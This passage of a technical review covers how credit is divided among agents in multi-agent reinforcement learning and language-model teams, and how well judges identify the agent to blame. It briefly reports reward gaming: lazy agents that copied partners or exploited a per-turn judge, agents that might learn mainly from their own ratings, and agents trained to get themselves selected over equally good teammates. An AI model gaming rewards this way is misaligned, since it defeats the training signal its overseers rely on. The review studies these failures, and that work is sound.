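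*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward before adding, so that a response has to be good in every respect. For example, rewards of +4 and −2 sum to 2, while two rewards of +0.5 sum to 1. Applying the logarithm of the logistic function to each reward first changes these totals to about −2.1 and −0.9, so the even pair scores higher.

The transformation is monotonic, so it fits the general form of Mu and colleagues' theory, although the limited-harm premise would then have to hold for the transformed rewards. The transformation also needs a meaningful zero, which preferences don't provide. And it may not be best for the team if every agent does well at every moment. If one robot should run down its battery so that the others can finish the job, a rule that penalises low individual rewards may prevent this, whereas a sum allows it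 when the gain is large enough.

Where a task reward already exists, the learned rewards can supplement it. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025) starts with uncrewed boats that can already carry out a pursuit task, collects feedback on individual boats and trains a reward model on it. It then trains the boats further on a combination of this model and the original reward. The original reward keeps the team working on the task, but somebody has to write it, and Mu and colleagues object that having to do so defeats the purpose of learning from preferences.

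### The experiments with MAGPIE

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on their own simulation of a phone production line and on three tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple simulations. The main baseline was QMIX trained on the true reward. Each main result is an average over five random seeds.

| Task | Agents | What the scripted judges rewarded | Result compared with true rewards |
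|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 3, identical | Getting close to landmarks without collisions | Slightly slower, marginally lower final return |
| Speaker-Listener | 2, different jobs | Naming the right landmark; travelling to the one named | Very similar learning curve |
| Reference | 2, different information | Getting close to the target while coordinating | Fast start, then similar progress |
| Phone production | 3, different stages | Output, with penalties for overflow and energy use | Similar final return |

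The phone line has three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. Parts wait in a buffer before each stage and are lost if it overflows. At each step, the team's true reward is 0.5 for every finished phone, minus 1 for every part lost and minus 0.02 for every unit of energy.

The scripted judges used nearly the same quantities. The mounting rule was based on mounting efficiency and the output of the whole line, with penalties for overflow at mounting and assembly. The assembly rule followed the same pattern, with penalties for overflow at assembly and testing. These rules already hold each agent responsible for harm to the next stage, so they help to satisfy the approval and limited-harm premises. Anyone who can write them could probably also write a workable team reward. The results show that MAGPIE can learn from well-designed separate labels, but not how it performs when judges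 overlook harm to teammates.

MAGPIE reached similar returns with segments of 5, 10 and 20 steps on the phone line, and longer segments made learning slightly faster. On Spread, it did about as well as training on the true reward in teams of three to six. After training, each agent's learned reward peaked near landmarks that no teammate occupied, so the reward models had learned to take teammates' positions into account.

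MAGPIE took only slightly more computing time than QMIX on Reference (13.6 hours versus 13.5). Labelling may be a greater burden. A team of three needs 900 labels in each round of questions, with a round every 500 iterations, but Mu and colleagues don't report the total. If an iteration is one 250-step episode and training on the phone line lasts 3 million steps, there would be 24 rounds and 21,600 labels. A script could manage that many, but it would be a lot of work for human judges.

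Mu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method on Spread. Learning got worse when they multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, and when they stopped collecting new preferences and recalculating old rewards. Multiplication is a weak alternative because preferences don't determine a reward's zero point. If two agents have rewards of −1 and −2, the product is +2, and raising the first reward to −0.5 lowers the product to +1. Removing the penalty for lower team totals left performance about the same, with slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that their rules already assess each agent's contribution to the team, so the penalty rarely has anything to correct.

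On Spread and the phone line, Mu and colleagues compared MAGPIE with two methods that learn from team preferences, as well as with true-reward training. The two methods were MAPT and a simpler one that fits a single team reward model, and MAGPIE did better than either on both tasks. But the team labels came from the same individual rules as MAGPIE's labels, not from a judge ranking the whole team. When those rules disagreed, Mu and colleagues made the team label random to imitate an overloaded human.

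If the three agents' labels were independent and evenly split, three quarters of the team labels would be random, by the same calculation as for mixed transitions. Real labels probably agree more often, which would lower that share. But a competent judge of the whole team would not choose at random whenever two agents deserved opposite judgements. If one agent gained much more than another lost, the judge could usually see that the team was better off. The result shows that random labels on mixed pairs hurt learning, but not that people would give such labels. A fairer test would rank the segments by the team's true reward, perhaps with realistic errors, and give both methods the same number of labels.

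## How is credit divided in teams of language models?

When the agents are language models, an action is a whole message, such as a plan, a database query or a block of code. The agents often work in turn, each reading the earlier messages, and a single message can determine the result. Suppose a planner picks the wrong table, a database agent writes a correct query for that table, and an analyst reports the output accurately. The final answer is wrong, but only the planner made a mistake.

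Older methods of dividing credit are hard to apply to teams of language models. COMA's critic scores every action an agent could have taken, but nobody can list every possible message. A method can only sample a few alternatives, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out. QMIX assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds this assumption hard to justify for language, because a message's effect depends heavily on its context. Value decomposition also relies on recurring situations, but language models rarely write the same response twice, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) notes.

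*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If the whole run shares one score, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Few methods assign credit to single messages. Of the 84 works hand-picked for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), 23 attach the training signal to agents and two attach it to messages.

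### Ranking everything the team wrote

MAPL, the framework in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* by Liu, Li, Chen and Amato, ranks whole joint trajectories, meaning everything that all the agents read and wrote during a task. It doesn't divide credit among the agents.

1. The agents attempt a task, and so does a comparator, which may be an earlier version of the agents or a different model.
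2. An annotator picks the better attempt. Ties drop out.
3. The algorithm keeps the pairs with the highest-scoring winners.
4. The agents train on these pairs, and the cycle starts again with fresh attempts.

MARLHF (multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback), one of MAPL's two variants, fits one reward model to the rankings, with the joint history and joint action as input. It then samples four attempts at each task and gives every agent in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's predicted reward minus the average over the four. Subtracting a group average comes from GRPO, a common algorithm for training single language models.

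MADPO (multi-agent direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and applies DPO to the team. When each agent sees only its own history, the probability of the joint trajectory is a product over agents, so the loss for a winning trajectory $\tau^w$ and a losing one $\tau^l$ is

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(M), \qquad M = \eta \sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi_i(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(\tau^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(\tau^l)}\right],$$

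where $\pi_i(\tau)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to its own messages in $\tau$.

The experiments use teams of two small models on four tasks. In the writing task, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one. In coding, one writes a helper function and the other the main function. In tool use, both issue function calls for the same request. In travel planning, one arranges the route and lodging while the other picks restaurants and attractions. The table gives the writing score, the share of programs that pass their tests, the share of correct tool use and the share of itineraries that make practical sense, all out of 100.

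| Method | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Two untrained agents in parallel | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Team GRPO with the true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| MARLHF, separate histories | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MADPO, separate histories | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MARLHF, shared history | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
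| MADPO, shared history | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |

Teams trained on team rankings clearly outperformed untrained teams in most cases, and the best MAPL results in writing and travel were within a point of team GRPO with the true reward. Using a team instead of a single model helped less, since a single model trained on preferences scored 65.0 in coding and 75.6 in travel, only 0.8 points below the best MAPL team in each. When an itinerary also had to meet the user's budget and wishes, the best MAPL version succeeded 14.5% of the time, while a single model trained with GRPO succeeded 25.0% of the time.

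Two of the ablations matter for dividing credit more finely. Collecting rankings throughout training, rather than all beforehand, raised MADPO's coding result from 23.0 to 58.5 with the same number of pairs. A central critic scored 75.2 in coding with the true reward but only 46.5 with MARLHF's learned reward. Liu and colleagues explain that the critic adds its own errors to those of the reward model. Methods that use a critic to estimate each agent's share of the credit would face the same difficulty.

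### What the team ranking leaves out

MADPO moves every agent towards its part of the winning trajectory and away from its part of the losing one. All agents get the same weight, $\eta\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(M))$, because $M$ is shared by the whole team. An agent that wrote the better helper function in the losing program therefore learns to write the worse one, as in the AMADPO example with equal weights. MARLHF's reward model also produces one number for the joint action, so the shared advantage has the same effect.

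In the coding results, 71.3% of programs passed their tests with team GRPO, but only 37.9% made a valid call to the helper function. If both figures cover the same programs, at least a third of all programs passed without using the first agent's work. A ranking based only on the tests would still reward that agent for those programs.

Liu and colleagues don't test labels for individual agents, so the experiments can't show whether such labels would have helped. All the rankings came from scoring functions, so the results also don't show how well people could compare the joint trajectories.

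### From labels to credits

Each of MAPL's labels records a preference between two attempts, and the algorithm needs many of them to learn what makes an attempt good. Most research on credit in language-model teams instead starts from a score for the finished work, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, and computes how much of that score each agent deserves. This avoids the need to judge each agent separately, but requires a task whose result can be scored. A reward model fitted to preferences can also supply the score, combining the two approaches.

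### Shapley shares after a success

Yang and colleagues propose dividing a successful team's score with the Shapley value. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and that each receives the change in score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{q} \Big( v\big(B_q \text{ with } i\big) - v\big(B_q\big) \Big).$$

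The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $q$ in which $n$ agents can join. $B_q$ is the group already present when agent $i$ joins, and $v$ gives the score when only the agents in a group do their jobs and a fixed substitute, such as a model that does nothing, replaces each of the others.

In an invented example, a planner (P), a database agent (D) and an analyst (A) together score 0.8. The database agent scores 0.6 alone, because its raw output can serve as an answer, and 1.0 with the planner. The analyst garbles part of the output, so the database agent and the analyst score only 0.4 without the planner. Any group without the database agent scores 0.

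| Order of joining | Change from P | Change from D | Change from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, A | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| P, A, D | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| D, P, A | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| D, A, P | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| A, P, D | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| A, D, P | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.2** | **+0.7** | **−0.1** |

The shares add up to the team's 0.8, and the analyst's share is negative even though the team succeeded. A shared reward would give each agent 0.8. Removing one agent at a time from the full team gives +0.4, +0.8 and −0.2, which add up to 1.0 instead of 0.8.

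The shares add up to the score only if a team of only substitutes scores zero. Yang and colleagues also allow a frozen language model as the substitute. If a team of three such models scored 0.3, the shares would add up to 0.5.

A single share also cannot describe an agent in every setting. The planner adds 0.4 when the database agent is present and nothing otherwise. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one fixed number per agent can reproduce the value of every group only if the agents never interact, but agents in most teams worth training do interact.

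The number of runs is another obstacle. Three agents form eight groups, but ten agents form 1,024, and each group may need its own run. Sampling 20 orders of ten agents takes only about 200 runs. Yang and colleagues reduce the work further by replaying the original run up to the removed agent's first message.

### Dividing a share among messages

An agent may send several messages, some more useful than others. Yang and colleagues have a judge label each message $s_{i,t}$ as +1, 0 or −1. If agent $i$ sends $k_i$ messages with an average label of $\bar s_i$, message $t$ receives

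$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left[\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s_i)\right], \qquad 0 < \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the database agent sent two messages, labelled +1 and 0, and $\lambda = 0.5$. Its share of 0.7 splits into 0.525 and 0.175.

A +1 label marks a message that pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, whether that was good or bad. The analyst's share is negative, so for the analyst +1 marks a harmful message. A judge who gave +1 to the analyst's good messages would teach it the opposite of what it should learn. Even when the labels are correct, the training signal can be weak. If the analyst sent one harmful message and one helpful one, the helpful message would earn at most zero, because with two messages neither weight can be negative.

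### The first error after a failure

When the team scores zero, there is no credit to divide, so Yang and colleagues look for the first message that put the run off track. A judge reads the beginning of the run and decides whether the team could still succeed. If so, the error comes later; otherwise, it is in the part the judge has read. Each answer halves the number of messages left to search, so a run of 64 messages takes about six checks.

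This search can miss the first error when an agent repairs it. Suppose message 2 of an eight-message run contains an error, message 4 repairs it and message 6 contains a new one. The judge first checks the run up to message 4, finds it on track and searches only the second half. The search ends at message 6 and misses message 2. Message 6 arguably explains the failure better, but the agent that wrote message 2 learns nothing from its mistake.

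The faulty message then becomes the rejected message in a preference pair. The preferred message is a better one for the same point in the run, taken from a correction or a similar successful run. A team failure thus yields a preference label for one agent. The pair suits DPO well because both messages respond to the same history. A second judge assesses the later messages separately, so that an agent that tried to repair the damage doesn't share the blame.

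Yang and colleagues report no experiments to test this theory. Other work has used Shapley credit in training. One such method, SHARP, scored 14.1% higher on average than the multi-agent baselines in its own tests, according to Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. SHARP also rewards the team result and good tool use, so Shapley credit may not account for all of that gain.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains a small Qwen model with Shapley credit to find contradictions in a set of documents. It compares three kinds of reward using an example in which two team members report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. If each member is rewarded for its own success, the first two both receive full credit for the same finding, so neither gains by looking elsewhere. A team reward gives the third member as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the credit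 for the finding between the first two and penalizes each member only for its own wrong claims.

### Asking what one agent added

Li and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the counterfactual contribution of a single agent. Their team has a Thinker, which writes reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. Their method, Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization (CCPO), has the Solver answer both with and without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's raw credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone.

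| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1 | +1 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −1 |

The same subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, since a team without a Solver gives no answer. The Solver instead trains on a mixture of the team's score and the score it gets when working alone.

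Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, as long as the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run. The subtraction reduces noise if the solo score is a better baseline than zero, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average score. Suppose the team and the lone Solver each succeed half the time on a problem, independently. The variance of the team's score is 0.25, but it rises to 0.5 after subtracting one fresh solo score, so the subtraction would add noise to GRPO. Li and colleagues rescale the credits before training, which may change this result, but their theorem doesn't show that CCPO improves on ordinary GRPO.

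In the experiments, the teams train on mathematics problems. The next table shows accuracy with GRPO on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. The last column shows the accuracy of the Solver from the CCPO team without its Thinker.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
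| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | not reported |

CCPO was ahead for all four models, and across all five test sets it beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. The individual gains are small, given that they come from single training runs and that each figure has a sampling error of about two points with 500 problems. CCPO also used extra computation for the solo answers.

The last column suggests that the Thinkers contributed little. Removing the Thinker lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points. With Llama and the larger Qwen2.5, the CCPO team's Solver alone did slightly better than the whole team trained on a shared reward, so part of CCPO's advantage may come from a better Solver rather than better teamwork.

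### Letting the agents rate each other

The second method from Li and colleagues, Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), needs no extra runs. The Thinker and the Solver each rate themselves and their partner on a fixed scale. SEPO blends an agent's rating of itself with its partner's rating of it, and converts the two blended scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to one. With the default settings, and leaving out an optional step that subtracts the group's average weight, the rewards are

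$$r_i = 1 + 0.2\,w_i \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad r_i = -1 - 0.2\,w_i \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

If the Thinker's weight is 0.4 and the Solver's is 0.6, they receive 1.08 and 1.12 for a right answer, and −1.08 and −1.12 for a wrong one. The agent with the higher rating therefore gets the larger penalty after a failure. This is fair if a high rating in a failed attempt means more responsibility for the result, but unfair if it means better work.

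The small factor of 0.2 should stop the agents from earning a high reward through ratings alone, because the correctness of the answer outweighs any rating. This protection can disappear later in training. If all the answers in a group are right, subtracting the group's average removes the reward of 1 for correctness and leaves only the differences in ratings. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge those differences and cancel the effect of the 0.2. On easy problems, the agents could then be learning mainly from ratings they produced themselves.

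SEPO's results were mixed. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, it beat the shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, lost three and tied six, while CCPO won seven, lost five and tied three. One of the three teams paired two different models. That team scored 82.5% with SEPO and 72.5% with the shared reward on a set of competition problems, and 87.4% and 87.2% on MATH500.

### Why better credit can only reduce noise

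Ben-Gal and Tong explain what methods like CCPO can and can't achieve. Most of their results concern routed teams, in which several models answer the same prompt in parallel, a router picks one answer, and only that answer receives a score $G$.

They compare three training signals. A shared reward gives $G$ to every agent. Winner-take-all gives $G$ only to the agent whose answer the router picked. A contribution signal gives each agent $G$ minus a baseline that doesn't depend on that agent's own answer, such as an estimate of what the router would have earned from the other agents' answers.

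To see why the baseline doesn't change the average update, let $\Psi_i$ be the direction that makes agent $i$'s answer more likely. An agent trained on a signal $X$ moves along $\Psi_i X$. Probabilities always add up to one, so $\Psi_i$ averages to zero over the answers the agent might have given. A baseline $B$ that ignores the agent's answer therefore averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_i\,(G - B)] = \mathbb{E}[\Psi_i\,G] = \nabla_i J,$$

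where $J$ is the team's expected score and $\nabla_i J$ is its gradient with respect to agent $i$'s parameters. A shared reward already follows the right gradient, so a contribution signal can only make the updates less noisy.

Winner-take-all follows a different gradient. Let $U_i$ be the reward that agent $i$ expects to collect by being picked. The team's score is the sum of these amounts, so

$$\text{winner-take-all update} = \nabla_i U_i = \nabla_i J - \nabla_i \sum_{j \ne i} U_j.$$

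The last term is the bias. Each agent learns to get itself selected, even over a teammate with an equally good answer. Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate this with a router that picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. In the table, agent 1's contribution is the team's expected score minus the expected score without agent 1.

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward, average | Winner-take-all for agent 1, average | Contribution of agent 1 |
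|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, the team would do just as well without agent 1, yet winner-take-all gives it a credit of 0.8. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 hurts the team by being picked so often, but winner-take-all gives it zero credit instead of a penalty. The bias disappears if the router ignores the answers, because an agent then can't take selections away from the others.

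These results also raise a problem for Shapley shares, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. When the database agent joins first, its contribution is what it can do without a planner. Training on such values partly teaches it to work in teams that don't exist. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when absent agents are deleted, only comparing the full team with the team minus one agent is guaranteed to keep the right gradient. The guarantee extends to Shapley values if, instead of deleting the absent agents, we average over the answers they usually write.

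### When a contribution signal is quieter

For a contribution signal $X = G - \beta + \text{error}$, Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of agent $i$'s update into three parts:

$$\text{variance} = \text{floor} + \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\omega_i\,(\beta - B^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\omega_i\,\zeta^2\big].$$

No signal of this form can remove the floor. The middle term grows with the distance between the baseline $\beta$ and the best possible baseline $B^*$. The last term comes from $\zeta$, the signal's remaining random error, which includes errors in estimating the contribution. The weight $\omega_i$ is the squared length of $\Psi_i$, and $\bar\omega_i$ is its average for the prompt.

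A poor estimate can therefore add more noise than it removes. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this with three Llama models that answered school mathematics problems. The figures show the noise relative to that of a shared reward, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Signal | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution, which needs every answer scored | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Contribution estimated from the picked answers | 1.90 | 15.4 |
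| Hybrid estimate | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The middle estimate corrects for unscored answers by dividing by the probability that the router would pick them. Once the router strongly favours one agent, the estimate divides by very small numbers. The hybrid leaves this division out of its baseline and estimates whether an answer is right from how many other answers agree with it. Its benefit depends on the algorithm. When GRPO divided by the standard deviation, the hybrid was 1.92 times as noisy as a shared reward.

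Reducing noise didn't help the three-agent teams learn. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid and 4.6 with a shared reward, a difference too small to show which was better. The nine-agent test had more noise to remove. Each team contained identical copies of an agent that saw the same prompts and rewards but trained on different signals. At the three planned learning rates, the copy trained on a contribution signal beat the copy trained on a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of those rates, four of ten shared-reward copies ended well below their starting accuracy, and none of the contribution-signal copies did.

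Winner-take-all also did well. It did worse than the contribution signal in 21 of 30 comparisons, but the difference is not clear. The router in this test picked agents at random, so winner-take-all had no bias. In eight small simulated systems with exact gradients, winner-take-all always ended below the shared reward. The argument about baselines covers agents that build on each other's messages, but none of the language-model tests do.

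### Teams that work in turn

Two methods from 2026 deal with such teams directly. *The Trace Is the State* introduces C3, which measures a message's value by replacing it with another message and rerunning everything after it. Because the new outcome comes from an actual run rather than a critic's prediction, repeated runs can reduce the remaining noise. In the planner example, C3 could replace the choice of table and let the database agent and the analyst respond to the new plan.

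Returning to an earlier step requires restoring more than the text, because the same conversation can lead to a different result if the database has changed since the first run. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang shows that when the text omits such facts, it may be impossible to tell from a record of messages and scores whether a message helped or harmed.

*COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution in a sequence of four small Qwen models that answer multiple-choice science questions. It groups the long responses by the option they choose, leaving five actions to compare, including no answer. When the team's reward required agreement on the correct option, COSAC reached a final reward of 0.910, against 0.838 for team GRPO with a shared reward, each with an uncertainty of about 0.04. The test used only ten questions, picked because the agents disagreed at first and had room to improve.

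Training can also reward individual steps, but this doesn't always stop an agent from leaving the work to its partner. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), lazy agents produced empty messages or copied the other agent's response. Adding a separately trained judge's score for every turn didn't fix this, apparently because the agents learned to exploit the judge. By contrast, Zhang reports gains on mathematics and data analysis for MAPPA, which uses an AI evaluator to score every action. Zhang warns against ranking methods by such figures, because the studies use different models, tasks and budgets.

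Some of the trouble with a shared reward may also come from how the algorithm scales it. Dr. MAS, another method in Zhang's survey, normalises each agent's advantages with that agent's own statistics instead of the whole team's. This kept training stable in cases where ordinary team GRPO broke down, and raised average accuracy on mathematics by 5.6%.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage, without individual credit, and lets the agents learn their roles and hierarchy. To support this, it cites StarCraft studies in which agents with shared parameters and only a team reward matched methods that use counterfactual baselines or value decomposition. This approach is compatible with Ben-Gal and Tong's theory, because a shared reward produces updates in the right direction on average.

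## How reliable are judgements of individual agents?

Methods that use per-agent labels need a judge that can tell one agent's contribution from another's. In the main experiments, the judges were scripts or language models.

| Method | Who labelled the individual agents | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | GPT-4o, according to Kou and colleagues | The agents' actions at each step |
| LCA | GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and a script | Descriptions of the state before and after a step |
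| AMADPO | A script | The quality of the policy that controlled each unit |
| MAGPIE | A script for each role | Hand-made scores for the role, effort and teamwork |

None of these labels came from people. Lin and colleagues call some of their rankings "human", but those came from the scripted rule.

AMADPO's script took its labels from the experiment's settings, so it could not mix up the units. MAGPIE's scripts calculated their scores from the simulation. It is unknown whether anyone could supply such labels without access to the simulator. The language models in DPM and LCA could make mistakes about which agent did what, but those mistakes show up only indirectly, in the returns of the trained teams.

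### Boats judged by a script

In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a judge mark each agent as good or poor over a whole episode. In their simulation, five crewless boats defend an island against five faster boats that head straight for it. The feedback can concern a boat's own conduct (intra-agent), its interaction with teammates (inter-agent) or the team's strategy (intra-team). These types help a judge organise observations but do not affect the learning algorithm. The experiments tested one rule of each type.

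| Type | What a good boat does | Accuracy with team labels | Accuracy with agent labels | Rule satisfied, before and after training | Island defended, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent | Stays inside a set circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7%, 72.4% | 85.3%, 84.7% |
| Inter-agent | Avoids risky crossings of a teammate's path | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6%, 45.0% | 85.3%, 89.5% |
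| Intra-team | Takes one attacker, matched by distance | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% | 85.3%, 88.7% |

The accuracy columns show how often the reward model predicted the judge's preferences. Agent labels helped most when a boat's conduct had to be compared with its teammates' conduct. Further training on the agent labels then made the boats follow each rule more often, and they defended the island as well as before, or nearly so.

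ChatGPT wrote only the code for the judge, a script that applied fixed criteria to the episode logs, although Kim and colleagues describe the judge as a language-model evaluator. The reward model's 99.3% accuracy therefore means that it learned the script's rule almost perfectly. It does not measure whether ChatGPT or a person could spot a dangerous crossing by watching the boats.

The reward model learns by comparing each good boat with each poor boat in the same episode. Three good boats and two poor ones give six comparisons. If all five break the rule, there are no comparisons, so the model learns nothing from some of the worst episodes. Each reward model also needed labels for 10,000 episodes, or 50,000 verdicts on single boats, which is easy for a script but a great deal of work for people.

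Kim and colleagues did not train any boats on the team labels because the reward models fitted to those labels had done worse. The study therefore shows that agent labels can make these rules easier to learn, but it doesn't compare the policies that the two kinds of label produce.

### Comments from people

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used people's written comments instead of rankings. Three simulated chefs in Overcooked must prepare and deliver a salad. Training pauses at most five times, with about 5,000 episodes between pauses. At each pause, a person watches videos of the team and writes what should change.

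GPT-4o then divides the comment into instructions for individual chefs or for the whole team, and turns each instruction into a reward by filling in a template. If the person writes that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, the red chef's new reward is minus its distance from the onion. A comment like this contains more information than a ranking, because the person identifies both an agent and a remedy. But the new reward depends only on distance, so a chef that picks up the onion and never puts it down gets the highest possible score. The original team reward therefore has to stay in the mixture.

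If the team scores better on the original reward than in the previous round, the method raises the weight of the newest reward; otherwise, it lowers that weight. This protects the team from some bad advice. But the chefs share the original reward, so when one chef gets good advice and another gets bad advice in the same round, the method raises or lowers the weight of both pieces of advice together.

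On one of the harder tasks, the full method reached an average return of 102.7, compared with 68.7 without the weight adjustment and 43.1 with a single round of comments at the start. Another table gives 164.8 for what appears to be the same task after only 400 training iterations, so the two tables probably measure returns differently. In that table, IPPO without comments reached 27.4 after 1,000 iterations. Each experiment used three random seeds.

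These gains suggest that a few comments from people can help a team considerably. They don't measure how often a person blamed the right chef, or how often GPT-4o passed the advice to the right one.

Wang and colleagues tested poor feedback by simulating a comment that falsely congratulated the team on finishing two salads and said there was nothing to improve. The team did only slightly worse than with IPPO alone. However, the comment contained no blame or request for change, so a confident correction aimed at the wrong chef would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much bad feedback can reduce performance, but in the worst case this bound exceeds the largest possible difference between any two policies.

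They also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can interpret video. In one example, the person noticed that the chefs were using the wrong ingredients and had to chop and mix them before serving. The model gave vague advice, such as improving coordination, and its feedback helped little. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Finding the culprit in a failed run

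*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models identify the agent responsible for a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 teams of language models. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents and produced the longest logs. The tasks are practical questions that often require searching the web or reading files.

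Three experts studied the benchmark's logs to find the earliest decisive error in each, meaning the first mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed a few seconds to compare two clips. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the experts sometimes disagreed about these cases before reaching a consensus. In many runs several agents made mistakes, and it was partly a matter of opinion which mistake was the most serious.

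GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the experts' answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Where a cell has two figures, GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the team's task for the first but not the second.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
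|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log | 54%, 51% | 55%, 53% | 13%, 14% | 5%, 4% |
| Step by step | 35%, 26% | 34%, 33% | 26%, 15% | 7%, 9% |
| Halving | 44%, 30% | 52%, 36% | 24%, 17% | 7%, 7% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the agent, but for finding the step in the generated teams' logs, it was worse than guessing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues state that every method beat chance at naming the agent, but in their own figures the step-by-step method scored 26% on the generated teams when it wasn't given the answer, against 29% for guessing. The 12% baseline for Magentic-One looks too low, because a random choice among five agents should be right 20% of the time.

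The halving results matter for Yang and colleagues, who propose finding the first error by a similar search. Searching a log of 64 steps takes six choices, and all of them have to be right. If each one is right 64% of the time, the search succeeds in about 7% of runs.

Log length had a large effect on accuracy. On Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Across all the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. Naming the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps raised the share of exact answers to 12%, but took almost nine times as much computation as reading the log once.

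Reasoning models did not solve the problem either. When they read the whole Magentic-One log, DeepSeek R1 named the right agent 57% of the time and OpenAI's o1 41%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. These scores date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so current judges may do better. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, and that difference still matters for training. A method that uses one label per agent for a whole run only needs the judge to assess each agent overall, while a method that rewards every message needs the harder judgement about individual steps.

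### Random errors and consistent bias

Two judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a planner works first and an analyst second, and the analyst causes 70% of their failures. One judge names the right agent 70% of the time and makes its errors at random. Another always blames the analyst, so it is also right 70% of the time. If we ask each judge about every failure several times and take the majority answer, their accuracy changes as follows.

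| Answers per failure | Judge with random errors | Judge who always blames the last agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |

With eleven answers, the first judge correctly identifies the planner in 92% of the failures the planner caused, while the second judge never does. Under the second judge, the planner therefore learns nothing from its mistakes, and the analyst receives a penalty in 30% of the failures even though it did its job. The second judge's answers always agree, so LCA would treat that judge's bias as confidence.

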